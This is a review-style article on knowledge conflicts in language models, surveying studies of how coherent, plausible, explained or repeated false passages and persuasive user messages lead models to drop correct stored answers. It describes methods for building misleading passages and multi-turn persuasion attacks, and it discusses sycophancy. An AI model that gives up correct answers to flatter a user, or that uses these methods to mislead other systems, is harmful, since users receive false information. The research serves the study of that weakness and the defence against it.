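# How coherence, persuasive argument and repetition lead language models to adopt false passages

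## How a supplied passage competes with what a model already knows

When a large language model answers a factual question, it can draw on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), and on any text supplied with the question. The two usually agree. When they disagree, the supplied text may be wrong, and the model has to follow one source, report both or decline to choose.

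In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US Department of Health and Human Services. With no document, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra. They then gave it a short passage in the style of a news report that named Julian Castro, and told it to check whether the passage was trustworthy and to use it as the main basis for its answer. o4-mini answered Castro. When the prompt instead asked for whichever answer it believed correct, o4-mini still answered Becerra after being given the same false passage.

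Stored knowledge is what a model can answer from its trained weights alone. Research papers mostly call it parametric memory, because "parameters" is another word for weights. It stops at the date of the training text and includes that text's mistakes. The input context is everything the model receives for a request: the question, the instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents. Reading a document does not change the weights, so o4-mini did not unlearn Becerra's name.

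Documents often reach the context through retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, a search system picks out documents that seem relevant, and software adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This gives the model access to recent news or private files that were not in its training data, but it also passes on any errors in the documents retrieved. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) noted in *ClashEval* that ChatGPT and Gemini already worked this way. They recalled headlines about Google's AI summaries advising people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned mistaken or satirical pages.

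### Which sources disagree

Rongwu Xu and colleagues gave the field its usual terms for these conflicts in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024). In a context-memory conflict, a supplied text contradicts the model's stored knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, the supplied texts contradict one another. An intra-memory conflict is within the model's weights, and it shows when the model answers the same question differently after the question is reworded. The Becerra case is only a context-memory conflict, because a single passage contradicts a single stored answer. If a search had returned one page naming Becerra and another naming Castro, the pages would have conflicted with each other, and the Castro page would also have conflicted with the stored answer.

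A model may also change its answer because the user disagrees with it, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tests for this by putting a sentence that endorses a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before a multiple-choice question and counting how often the model picks that option. A retrieved document isn't presented as the user's opinion, so a model that follows it is more plausibly treating it as evidence than trying to please the user.

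Sycophancy is hard to separate cleanly from updating on context, because a user's opinion is also information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use "in-context updating" for any revision of an answer in light of what the context contains. Factual sycophancy is then the case where the new information is the user's own mistaken belief, offered without support. To separate the user's influence from that of the claim itself, they keep a false claim fixed and attribute it to the user, a neutral third party, an expert or a lookup tool. In another test, they tell the model that a private grader will read its answers and the user will not. If the model agrees only to please the user, its answers should change.

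### Contradicting passages and misinformed passages

A contradicting passage supports a different answer from the one the model has stored, so the same passage can contradict one model and not another. A misinformed passage makes a false claim on the point in question, regardless of what its author intended or which model reads it.

A passage that contradicts a model's stored answer can be false or true, as two examples from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* show. Asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, the model answered Paris. The researchers then gave it a contradicting passage claiming that the capital is Néma, which is false, so adopting it would be an error. Asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, the model named Martin Ransohoff. The contradicting passage named Otto Preminger, who did produce it, so adopting that passage would correct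 the model's answer. A web page crediting Ransohoff would also be false, but it would count as a supporting passage for this model because it agrees with the stored answer.

Outside experiments, passages that contradict what a model learned in training are often true. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a common cause of conflict. When the world changes after training ends, the newer text is right.

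Shapira and colleagues judge whether a model was reasonable to change its answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true, because the model doesn't have the correct answer to check against. Credible evidence can be misleading, for example, and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a reader's belief, but the experiments mostly record only whether the answer changed.

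### The usual experiment

Most studies of the subject use the same basic design. In 2023, Xie and colleagues applied it to eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and added two checks.

1. Ask the question without documents. The researchers put each question to the model alone and requested an answer together with a paragraph of grounds for it. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 short questions about people, films, places and the like, and StrategyQA, 2,290 true-or-false questions that each need several facts.
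2. Record the answer. It counts as the stored answer whether or not it is right, and the paragraph of grounds can serve later as a supporting passage. Questions on which the model said it did not know drop out.
3. Build a passage for another answer. On PopQA, a right answer gave way to a different one of the same type, such as another person or another city. Where the stored answer was wrong, the researchers used the true answer instead. On StrategyQA they swapped true and false. ChatGPT then wrote a short text in support of the new answer, with permission to invent content as long as it was realistic.
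4. Check that the passage supports its answer. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, screened every passage. The researchers compared its verdicts with their own on 200 examples and found it 99% accurate.
5. Check that the stored answer is firm. They showed the model its own paragraph from the first step and asked again. If the answer changed even then, it had never been settled, and the question went out. On PopQA this happened in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4 and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, an open model.
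6. Ask again with the contradicting passage in the context, and classify the response. The model had to choose between the stored answer, the passage's answer and "Uncertain".

The filters left 9,544 of the 14,267 PopQA questions for GPT-4 and only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Each remaining question pairs a firm answer from the model with a passage containing a plainly stated claim, which is cleaner than what a search engine returns. Each model is also tested on its own set of questions, so a difference between two models may partly reflect the different questions.

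Other groups vary the steps. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counts an answer as stored only if the model gives it under several phrasings and also rejects the opposing answer. This guards against models' known tendency to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question asserts. Lai and Huang use a single unaided answer, which is easier to collect again for every new model. For each question, they write three passages of matched length: one true, one false and one that leaves the question open. Wu and colleagues start from a real document and alter the relevant fact in it.

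### Adoption rate and memorization ratio

A model adopts a passage when it gives the passage's answer instead of its stored one. The adoption rate is the share of all responses in which this happens. The memorization ratio, which Xie and colleagues took from earlier work, is the share of stored answers among only those responses that give either the stored answer or the passage's answer.

Suppose that three models each answer 100 questions with a contradicting passage in view. The figures are invented.

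| Model | Stored answer | Passage answer | "Uncertain" | Adoption rate | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60/100 = 60% | 30/90 = 0.33 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40/100 = 40% | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40/100 = 40% | 20/60 = 0.33 |

Model A has a higher adoption rate than model B, but the order reverses on the memorization ratio, which counts only responses that give either the passage's answer or the memorized one. Among those responses, model B gives the passage's answer four times out of five, and model A two times out of three. Model C matches B on one measure and A on the other. If u is the share of responses that give neither answer and M is the memorization ratio, the adoption rate equals (1 − M) × (1 − u). The two measures carry the same information only when u is zero.

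The same reversal appears in real data. Wu and colleagues tested several 2024 models on questions where the model's unaided answer was right and the document was wrong. GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time, its own 32.7% and something else 6.5%. For Llama 3 the figures were 52.9%, 20.8% and 26.3%. GPT-4o therefore has the higher adoption rate but also the higher memorization ratio (0.35 against 0.28), which excludes responses that matched neither answer. Which model leans more on documents depends on whether one counts those responses, which make up about a quarter of Llama 3's total.

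How hedges and refusals are counted can change whether a result holds. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) repeated the same analysis, counting them as keeping the stored answer, as adopting the passage, or as a separate category. The main pattern held under every treatment for four of five models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was statistically significant under some treatments but not others.

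### What the measures hide

Xie and colleagues used forced choice because a model writing freely may mention both answers, and a scoring program then can't tell which one is the model's answer. But forced choice prevents the model from saying "the document names Castro, but the nominee was Becerra", which is arguably the most useful reply to someone who has been given a bad document. Sun and colleagues include tasks in which the correct response is to report both answers and explain the disagreement. Neither the adoption rate nor the memorization ratio counts this kind of response.

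When models answer in free text, the difficulty lies in classifying their answers. Jeripity Venkata searched responses for matching strings of at least six characters, a rule that can miss short surnames. Lai and Huang used one language model to judge responses and a second to check the first. The two agreed on 92.0% of 200 sampled responses, but on only 80% of those the first had labelled as some other error.

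A language model used as a judge has stored knowledge of its own. Sun and colleagues describe a question asking whether a toothache can be treated at home, paired with a passage that says it can and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". The tested model repeated the passage, as its task required, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. In a sample of 50 responses, chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.90 between the humans. The researchers returned to multiple choice for most of their tasks.

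How often a model adopts a passage also depends on the instruction. If a model is told to answer only from the document and does so, its answer reveals little about which source it would otherwise favour. Jeripity Venkata showed five models the same false or contradicting sentence on each of 100 PopQA questions under two instructions. All five gave the document's answer essentially every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the rate ranged from 6.1% (GPT-5.5) to 70.8% (DeepSeek V3). Adoption rates therefore mean little unless the prompt is reported with them. Xie and colleagues' wording for a single contradicting passage falls between these two instructions, asking the model to choose "according to the given information (and your knowledge)".

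The largest distortion comes from stored answers that are wrong. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-4 without documents was wrong on about 6,950 of the PopQA questions (48.7%). For each of these, the contradicting passage supported the true answer. Later checks removed about 4,650 of the questions GPT-4 had answered, leaving 9,544. Even if it had been wrong on all of the removed questions, about 2,300 of the remaining ones, nearly a quarter, would still have set a wrong stored answer against a true one. So when models in the study readily adopted coherent contradicting passages, they were sometimes correcting mistakes.

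The remedy is to report the cases separately, as *HealthContradict* (2025), a biomedical test, does with two rates. Vulnerability to misleading context is the share of the questions a model gets right unaided that it gets wrong after reading an incorrect document. Over-reliance on stored knowledge is the share of the questions it gets wrong unaided that it still gets wrong after reading a correct document. Wu and colleagues point out that a test needs both correct and incorrect documents, because a model that ignored every document would score perfectly on a test with only incorrect ones.

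GPT-5.1 adopted false answers more than twice as often on questions it had not answered correctly unaided as on those it had. Lai and Huang gave it false passages about events from before its training cutoff, with a prompt asking for the answer it believed correct. It adopted the false answer on 42.7% of all the questions. The rate was 33.1% on the 1,422 questions it had answered correctly unaided and 76.4% on the other 403.

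## Coherence and fluency in a single contradicting passage

Models can adopt a false claim much more often from one passage than from another. In 2023, Xie and colleagues swapped one name in a paragraph and found that models tended to keep their stored answers. When ChatGPT wrote a whole paragraph supporting a different answer, the models usually adopted that answer. The researchers attributed the difference to coherence. Later papers have often repeated that explanation, although the two kinds of paragraph also differ in other ways.

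### Five properties of a passage

Coherence is how well the sentences of a text fit together and support the same answer. Fluency is how natural and well formed the wording is. Plausibility is how well the content fits what the reader already knows. Length is the amount of text. Direct support is how explicitly the text states the answer to the question.

The table starts with a short false passage answering the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" (Mary Shelley did), then changes one property at a time. All the passages are invented.

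| Passage | Change |
|---|---|
| Lord Byron wrote *Frankenstein*. He began the novel at Lake Geneva in 1816, and it appeared in London two years later. | None (starting point) |
| Lord Byron wrote *Frankenstein*. She began the novel at Lake Geneva in 1816, aged eighteen, and married Percy Shelley that winter. | Less coherent: the second sentence fits Mary Shelley, not Byron |
| *Frankenstein*, Lord Byron he wrote it. At Lake Geneva in 1816 he begin the novel, and two year later in London it appear. | Less fluent |
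| Julius Caesar wrote *Frankenstein*. He began the novel in Gaul in 52 BC, and it appeared in Rome two years later. | Less plausible: the sentences agree with each other but not with history |
| Lord Byron wrote *Frankenstein*. He began the novel at Lake Geneva in 1816, and it appeared in London two years later. The lake lies between Switzerland and France and is one of the largest in western Europe. | Longer, with nothing more about the author |
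| At Lake Geneva in 1816, Lord Byron began the novel about a student who builds a creature from dead bodies. It appeared in London two years later. | Less direct: the reader has to recognise the book from its plot |

A language model asked to argue for a false answer tends to write text that is coherent, fluent, fairly long and direct all at once, so experiments rarely separate these properties cleanly.

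### From swapped names to written passages

Longpre and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made entity substitution the standard way to create a conflict. They replaced the correct answer in passages with another name and left the rest unchanged. The models often still gave the answer they had learned in training. According to Jeripity Venkata, they ignored the document in about 47% of cases across seven models.

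Xie and colleagues tried the same method on newer models. They took the paragraph a model had written to support its stored answer and replaced each exact mention of the correct name with a random name of the same type. In their example, the question was about the capital of the United States, and the edited paragraph described London as the capital and the Washington Monument as one of its landmarks. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C., although it had been prompted to answer according to the evidence in the paragraph.

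They then gave the models ChatGPT's newly written passages on the same PopQA questions, and most answers changed to match the passage. Jeripity Venkata gives the adoption rate as about 96%. The models also seldom chose "Uncertain" when it was an option. Given two contradicting passages and no supporting one, PaLM 2 chose it on 1.8% of PopQA questions and the other seven models on less than 1%. The rates were higher on StrategyQA, at 22.6% for PaLM 2, 10.0% for GPT-4, 5.6% for ChatGPT and at most 2.1% for the five open models.

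When Llama 2 7B adopted the passage's answer, it usually assigned that answer a high probability, at least 95% in 91.3% of 1,000 cases. The sample contains only cases of adoption, so it doesn't show how often adoption happened. ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept their stored answers more often when the question concerned a popular subject.

Xie and colleagues also read 50 randomly chosen cases in which a model had kept its stored answer despite a generated passage that contradicted it. They attributed 34 of these to an ambiguous passage, a false answer that contradicted common sense, or a question that strongly suggested its own answer. An ambiguous passage lacks direct support for its answer, and an answer that contradicts common sense lacks plausibility, so direct support and plausibility both seem to matter even among passages written to be coherent.

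Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between the 2021 and 2023 results to coherence and gives its size as 49 percentage points. That figure is the rate at which models gave up their answers in one study minus the rate at which they kept them in the other. If models either kept or gave up their answer in every response, the adoption rates are about 53% and 96%, and the gap is about 43 points. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the comparison within the 2023 study, which kept both the same, is better evidence.

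### What a swapped name leaves behind

Xie and colleagues' explanation for the Washington example is that the rest of the text still points to the old answer. The model may detect that the text is inconsistent and give it less weight, or the words "Washington Monument" may make "Washington" a more probable output without any assessment of the text. Both mechanisms would produce the same answer, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

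The London sentence isn't strictly contradictory, since a city called London could have a monument to George Washington. It looks wrong only to a reader who knows where the monument stands. Other swaps leave no such clue. ChatGPT's paragraph on the Kingdom of France described Paris as a capital chosen for its central location and strategic importance, and its sentences would still fit together if Néma replaced Paris. Because Néma is a town in Mauritania, the text would be implausible but not incoherent. How much coherence a swap destroys depends on how much of the remaining text is specific to the original name.

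This may help to explain why models in *ClashEval* often adopted a false claim after a single fact was changed in a real document. On questions the models had answered correctly unaided, Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus adopted the altered fact 31.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 40.1%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 49.0% and GPT-3.5 62.6%. Many of the altered facts were doses, dates or sporting records. A page of Olympic results reads just as well with a different time in it, so the surrounding text offers little sign of the change. GPT-4o wrote the altered excerpts for drug doses and news, so it could also have adjusted related details.

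Bayes' rule gives an idea of how strongly coherence should count as evidence that a passage is true. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 95% of true passages and 90% of false ones are coherent. Coherence then multiplies the odds that a passage is true by 95/90, or about 1.06, while incoherence halves them (5/10). If only 20% of false passages were coherent, because most came from careless swaps, coherence would multiply the odds by 95/20, or 4.75. A botched swap is therefore good reason to doubt a passage, but coherence is very weak evidence of truth once a language model can write a coherent case for anything.

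### Other differences between swapped and generated passages

The comparison in Xie and colleagues changes more than coherence. Every generated passage had passed a check that it supported its answer, which a text with a swapped name can easily fail. The generated passages also tend to repeat themselves. The one for Néma calls the town the capital in three of its four sentences. It also cites an official government website, which adds an appeal to authority.

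The false answers were also chosen differently. The swapped-in name was a random one of the same type, so a footballer could replace a film producer. Where the stored answer was right, the generated passages argued for an answer that fits the same relation, such as another producer. Such an answer is more plausible than a random name, regardless of how the passage is written.

Two further tests in the study used very short or fragmented evidence. Both tested only ChatGPT and included a supporting passage alongside the contradicting one, so they measure the passages' relative influence, not the effect of one passage alone. With both passages whole, ChatGPT gave the contradicting answer on 56.7% of PopQA questions. This fell to 18.8% when the researchers cut the contradicting passage to its bare answer, but only to 54.9% when they cut the supporting passage instead. In the other test, they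 split the StrategyQA evidence that ChatGPT had relied on into separate facts. ChatGPT then switched to the intact opposing passage in 38.2% of cases.

Despite the 18.8% result, a contradicting passage can succeed without detail when the model sees no rival passage. In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata placed one bare sentence with a wrong answer, such as the name of the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions and gave no instruction about what to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. DeepSeek V3 ranged from 94.0% on the most popular subjects to 97.3% on the least popular. Only Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell much lower, from 94.7% on the least popular subjects to 72.0% on the most popular.

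Some of those answers replaced ones that were already wrong, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered only 52% of the questions correctly unaided and GPT-5.5 only 62%. A model may also treat a statement placed directly before a question as a premise that the user wants it to accept. Even so, the models gave those answers without a paragraph of invented background. The experiment doesn't vary coherence, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, but it does narrow what coherence could explain. A single sentence has no other sentence to contradict, so the high adoption rate is compatible with the idea that incoherence lowers adoption. It gives no evidence that adding coherent detail raises adoption, which at 98% or 99% has almost no room to increase.

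*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) has the same difficulty. It compares "substitution" conflicts with "coherent" ones. The substitution conflict is a single sentence naming the wrong capital, followed by the same sentence with the name left blank for the model to complete. The coherent conflict is a paragraph of supporting detail, often written by a model such as GPT-4. The paper describes the paragraph as the harder case, in which models almost inevitably give the false answer. But the single sentence is also perfectly coherent and contains no leftover clue to the true capital, so the two conditions differ in length, detail and persuasion, not in coherence.

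Their measurements inside the models suggest that the two kinds of text do have different effects. On questions about capitals with a coherent paragraph in the prompt, Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, gave the stored answer an average probability of only 0.03. The researchers also switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Removing one head raised the probability of the passage's answer by 0.13 in the single-sentence conflicts and lowered it by 0.17 in the paragraph conflicts, so the same head can promote the stored answer with one kind of text and the passage's answer with the other. This difference can't be traced to coherence either, because the two kinds of text differ in several properties at once.

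### Explanations, length and plausibility

The 2026 version of *Task Matters* comes closer to separating the properties. Sun and colleagues start from questions on which real sources disagree. For example, some sources give fishing as the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, while others give fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. The researchers use the source that disagrees with the model's stored answer as a plausible contradicting passage, which need not be false. GPT-4o then writes two variants. In one, the passage also explains why its answer is right and the stored one is wrong. The Kodimunai passage, for instance, says that fishing was once central but that better education has since moved people into other professions. In the other variant, both the passage and its answer are implausible. One such passage says that the US Navy adopted the Whitehead torpedo in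 1752, decades before the United States existed.

When the models were instructed to answer multiple-choice questions using only the passage, the passage's answer counted as correct. When they were instructed to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge, the stored answer counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five open models.

| Model | Passage only: plausible | Passage only: with explanation | Passage only: implausible | Own knowledge: plausible | Own knowledge: with explanation | Own knowledge: implausible |
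|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 55.1 | 11.9 | 7.4 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 | 20.2 | 4.8 | 31.6 | 18.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 57.4 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Explanations made the passages harder to ignore. When told to answer from their own knowledge, all five models kept fewer of their stored answers if the passage came with an explanation, and Qwen2.5-14B kept almost none. When told to use only the passage, four of the five gave its answer more often if it came with an explanation. OLMo2-7B gave it slightly less often, but that result is based on only 177 questions.

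An explanation also makes a passage longer, so as a control, Sun and colleagues repeated the plain passage until it was about as long as the explained one. Under the passage-only instruction, repetition worked about as well as the explanation or better. Under the own-knowledge instruction, it moved the models much less from their stored answers than the explanation did. Length alone therefore doesn't account for the effect of explanations when a model is told to use its own knowledge. However, repeating a passage also repeats its answer, so neutral padding, like the sentence about the size of Lake Geneva in the *Frankenstein* example, would isolate length better.

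Other studies show that matching length is practical. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) asked models for passages of about a given number of words and kept the setting that best matched retrieved passages of 100 words. Lai and Huang also matched length. Neither control was built to compare a coherent false passage with an incoherent one. The research still lacks a test that keeps the length, the number of times the answer appears and the directness of the claim the same, and changes only whether the other sentences fit the claim.

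When models were told to use their own knowledge, every one kept its stored answer more often when the contradicting passage was implausible than when it was plausible. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, was right 89.2% of the time with a passage that agreed with it, 33.7% with a plausible contradicting passage and 71.8% with an implausible one. The effect was mixed when the open models were told to use only the passage. Three gave the passage's answer less often if it was implausible, but Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B gave it more often, so implausibility evidently doesn't stop a model from reporting what a text says.

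These comparisons don't isolate plausibility. The prompt for the implausible passages also told GPT-4o to remove any explanation, and explanations have their own effect. The plausible passages came from existing sources, while GPT-4o rewrote the implausible ones. The answer also changes, so a model choosing among four options can reject "1752" as a date for the torpedo without weighing the passage.

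In the 2026 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues dropped their 2025 claim that models prefer plausible text. The claim rested on a test that gave models a supporting and a contradicting passage side by side. Models scored better when the contradicting passage was implausible, but a correct answer had to report both sides, so a higher score doesn't show which passage a model preferred. They also warn that models don't necessarily rely more on a more plausible passage.

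*ClashEval* varied how plausible its false documents were. Wu and colleagues multiplied doses, records and figures from the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved dates by up to 100 years in either direction. For names and places they used slight, significant and comical changes, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The further the false value was from the true one, the less often models adopted it. Claude Opus followed false documents about 30% less often than GPT-4o at the same degrees of change.

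Individual cases were less regular than the trend. GPT-4o's stored answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the source page gave 30 mg. The model adopted the correct 30 mg and also a false 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the altered page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. On another question, its stored answer for the birthplace of a man born in Simferopol was Kharkiv. It adopted Sevastopol when the page gave that city. When the page gave "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, apparently because the garbled name was enough of a hint.

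A reader following Bayes' rule would also resist distant values more, because they are less likely to begin with. Falling adoption is therefore partly a sign of good judgement, but a model that accepts a 50% overdose and rejects a tenfold one is protected only from the larger error. Similar limits appear in the 2026 data. Jeripity Venkata examined the 60 cases in which Llama 4 Maverick had resisted a bare false sentence. Most concerned questions the model had answered correctly unaided. A minority involved impossible claims, such as that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

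### Fluency

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each next word of a text easy to predict. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. The measure isn't purely about style. After "Julius Caesar wrote", few models would expect *Frankenstein*, so the Caesar passage would have a higher perplexity than the Byron passage even though both are good English. A preference for low perplexity could be a preference for smooth wording, for familiar content or for both.

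The closest recent study is *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* by Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026). They tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters at successive stages of training, using three sets of questions or claims with accompanying passages. In two of the sets, the passages contradict established facts, so a response that matches the passage counts as adoption. For each property of a passage, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen passage the model followed scored higher on that property than a randomly chosen passage it did not follow. A value of 0.5 means that the property has no relation to adoption.

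During supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example instructions and responses, all the models came to favour passages with low perplexity. They also came to favour shorter passages and those that shared more words with the question. (The paper's abstract says "high length", but its results and conclusion say shorter.) These preferences didn't make the models more accurate at using passages. A later training stage, which teaches a model to prefer some responses over others, removed most of the preferences in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but strengthened the preference for shared words in an 8-billion-parameter one. This suggests that such preferences depend on the training data and aren't a fixed feature of language models.

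The preference for shorter passages seems to conflict with ChatGPT's preference for longer ones in 2023, but the two studies made different comparisons. Xie and colleagues put two opposing passages in the same prompt, and longer passages on StrategyQA generally contained more reasoning steps. Wangsajaya and colleagues compared passages across different questions. A longer passage may contain more evidence, or it may make the answer harder to find, and a character count can't distinguish the two.

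In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers tried to predict the quality of a model's answer before it was generated. Adding the perplexity of the retrieved passages raised the accuracy score of their predictions from 0.2454 to 0.2821 with one common search method, and measures of readability helped slightly more. The study isn't about false passages, and clear text may improve answers simply because its information is easier to find.

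All of this evidence is correlational. Passages with low perplexity may also be more plausible, more direct or about better-known subjects, and any of these could be the reason models follow them. One of the test sets used by Wangsajaya and colleagues consists of the passages ChatGPT wrote for the 2023 experiments, which are probably all fluent, so it can show little about the difference between good and bad prose. A direct test would give a model the same false claims in good English and in broken English, as in the two Byron passages, and compare the adoption rates. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 is known to have done this, so the effect of fluency alone remains unmeasured.

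## Persuasive argument, writing style and claimed authority

Two passages can be equally coherent and fluent and still argue for the same false claim in quite different ways. Researchers describe several of these differences as persuasiveness, but models don't respond to them all alike. Four kinds are worth separating, shown here with invented sentences for the false claim that Lord Byron wrote *Frankenstein*:

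- Reasons are statements that would support the claim if they were true: "The surviving manuscript is in Byron's handwriting."
- Rhetorical appeals work on the reader's feelings or loyalties: "Byron died without the credit he deserved, and it is time to put that right."
- Surface style is the wording of the claim, which can be confident or hesitant, formal or casual: "The novel is beyond question Byron's."
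- Source cues concern where the text comes from, such as its author, publisher, date or page design: "By a professor of English literature, updated this week."

A reader following Bayes' rule would give weight to cited evidence, claimed authority, or a confident or emotional tone only to the extent that each accompanies true claims more often than false ones. A manuscript in Byron's handwriting would be strong evidence that he wrote a novel if it existed, but anyone can claim that there is one. A professor's name is useful evidence only if the professor really wrote the page. A confident or emotional tone is weak evidence of who wrote a novel.

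### Real web pages in competition

People judge a website partly by its references and tone. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether language models do the same. They built ConflictingQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which real websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer.

GPT-4 wrote questions for each topic. The researchers turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, searched Google for both and took the top 20 results for each. Claude Instant and GPT-4 judged which answer each page supported, and the researchers kept only the pages on which the two models agreed. From each page, they took the 512-token passage that best matched the question. The version for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

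In the test, a model read one paragraph supporting Yes and one supporting No, and had to answer with one of those words. The prompt told it to "use only the information in the above text". Each pair ran in both orders, because the order of passages can affect the answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. For a Yes paragraph p with k opponents,

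win rate(p) = (number of Yes answers) / 2k.

If a Yes paragraph were paired with six opposing paragraphs and the model answered Yes in nine of the twelve runs, the paragraph's win rate would be 75%. A win rate compares passages with one another and, unlike an adoption rate, doesn't involve the model's stored answer.

The researchers first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not correlate with it in any of the five models (Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant). Perplexity and positive sentiment had small effects that varied from model to model. The best predictor was relevance, measured as the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the paragraph. Relevance correlated strongly with win rate in every model except GPT-4, which had a sample of only 38, compared with at least 242 for each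 of the other models.

They then edited the Yes paragraphs, mostly with Claude Instant, and measured the win rate again. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph, which should barely affect its style or relevance. The table lists the ten edits and, for each, the average length in words of the longest phrase that the edited paragraph shared with the question.

| Edit | Group | Longest shared phrase |
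|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the question | Relevance | 6.89 |
| Rewrite that emphasises the question | Relevance | 5.08 |
| One added sentence making the answer obvious | Relevance | 3.64 |
| Added sentences containing keywords | Relevance | 2.47 |
| Added background information | Style | 2.46 |
| Name and phone number of an invented author | Style | 2.41 |
| Scientific references | Style | 2.38 |
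| More confident wording | Style | 2.17 |
| More objective wording | Style | 2.15 |
| More technical wording | Style | 1.97 |

The relevance edits raised the win rate significantly compared with the control, while the style edits generally left it about the same or lowered it. The opening line is the clearest example of the effect of relevance. It substantially raised the share of Yes answers, although it contains only the words "The following text is about the question" and the question itself, which give no reason to answer Yes.

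This result is strong evidence against the idea that models adopt whatever sounds persuasive, because Wan and colleagues used real web text and a control edit, and the features that didn't help are ones that influence human readers. The researchers also had models rate the credibility of single pages from one to five. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so a model's opinion of a page is a poor guide to whether the model will follow it.

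Some of the edits changed more than the property they were meant to change. One of the relevance edits also adds direct support, because it inserts a sentence that makes the answer obvious, for example that producing a bottle of water uses more water than the bottle contains. The style rewrites seem to have removed relevant words. Adding a phone number leaves the rest of a paragraph unchanged, so its figure of 2.41 should be close to that of the original text, and the confident, objective and technical versions all fell below it. In one published example, the objective rewrite of a page about landline telephones also dropped the page's advice to use a landline to verify strange requests. Losing such content could lower a page's win rate and could also hide a small benefit from the new style.

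### Arguing models out of correct answers

Persuasion looked much more powerful in conversations. In *The Earth is Flat because…*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to talk five models out of correct answers. Their dataset, Farm ("Fact to Misinform"), starts from 1,500 easy questions that GPT-4 could answer correctly. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence false statement and then longer messages supporting it with the three appeals of classical rhetoric (logic, credibility and emotion).

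One question is who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The correct answer is Jonah, and the false statement is that it was Noah. In the logical message, the speaker claims that the only whale able to swallow a man had died out by Jonah's time. In the credibility message, the speaker claims to have studied Aramaic, Hebrew and Greek all their life. In the emotional message, the speaker asks the reader to imagine how the story astonished people in ancient times.

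Each test began only if the model had answered the question correctly. The user asserted the false statement, then either repeated it or sent messages with one type of appeal for up to three more turns. After every turn the researchers asked the question again, but they left this check out of the conversation history so that it couldn't influence later turns. The misinformed rate is the share of initially correct answers that had become wrong by the fourth turn. Answers of "don't know" didn't count as wrong.

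The table gives misinformed rates for questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. In each cell, the first figure is for messages that only denied the correct answer ("not Jonah"), and the second is for messages that named a specific wrong answer.

| Model | Logic | Credibility | Emotion | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.2 / 16.4 | 45.2 / 15.2 | 28.0 / 8.1 | 13.7 / 3.6 |
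| ChatGPT | 66.8 / 58.7 | 59.8 / 48.5 | 62.3 / 40.6 | 64.4 / 43.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2 / 40.0 | 59.3 / 45.9 | 54.3 / 30.8 | 56.9 / 29.7 |
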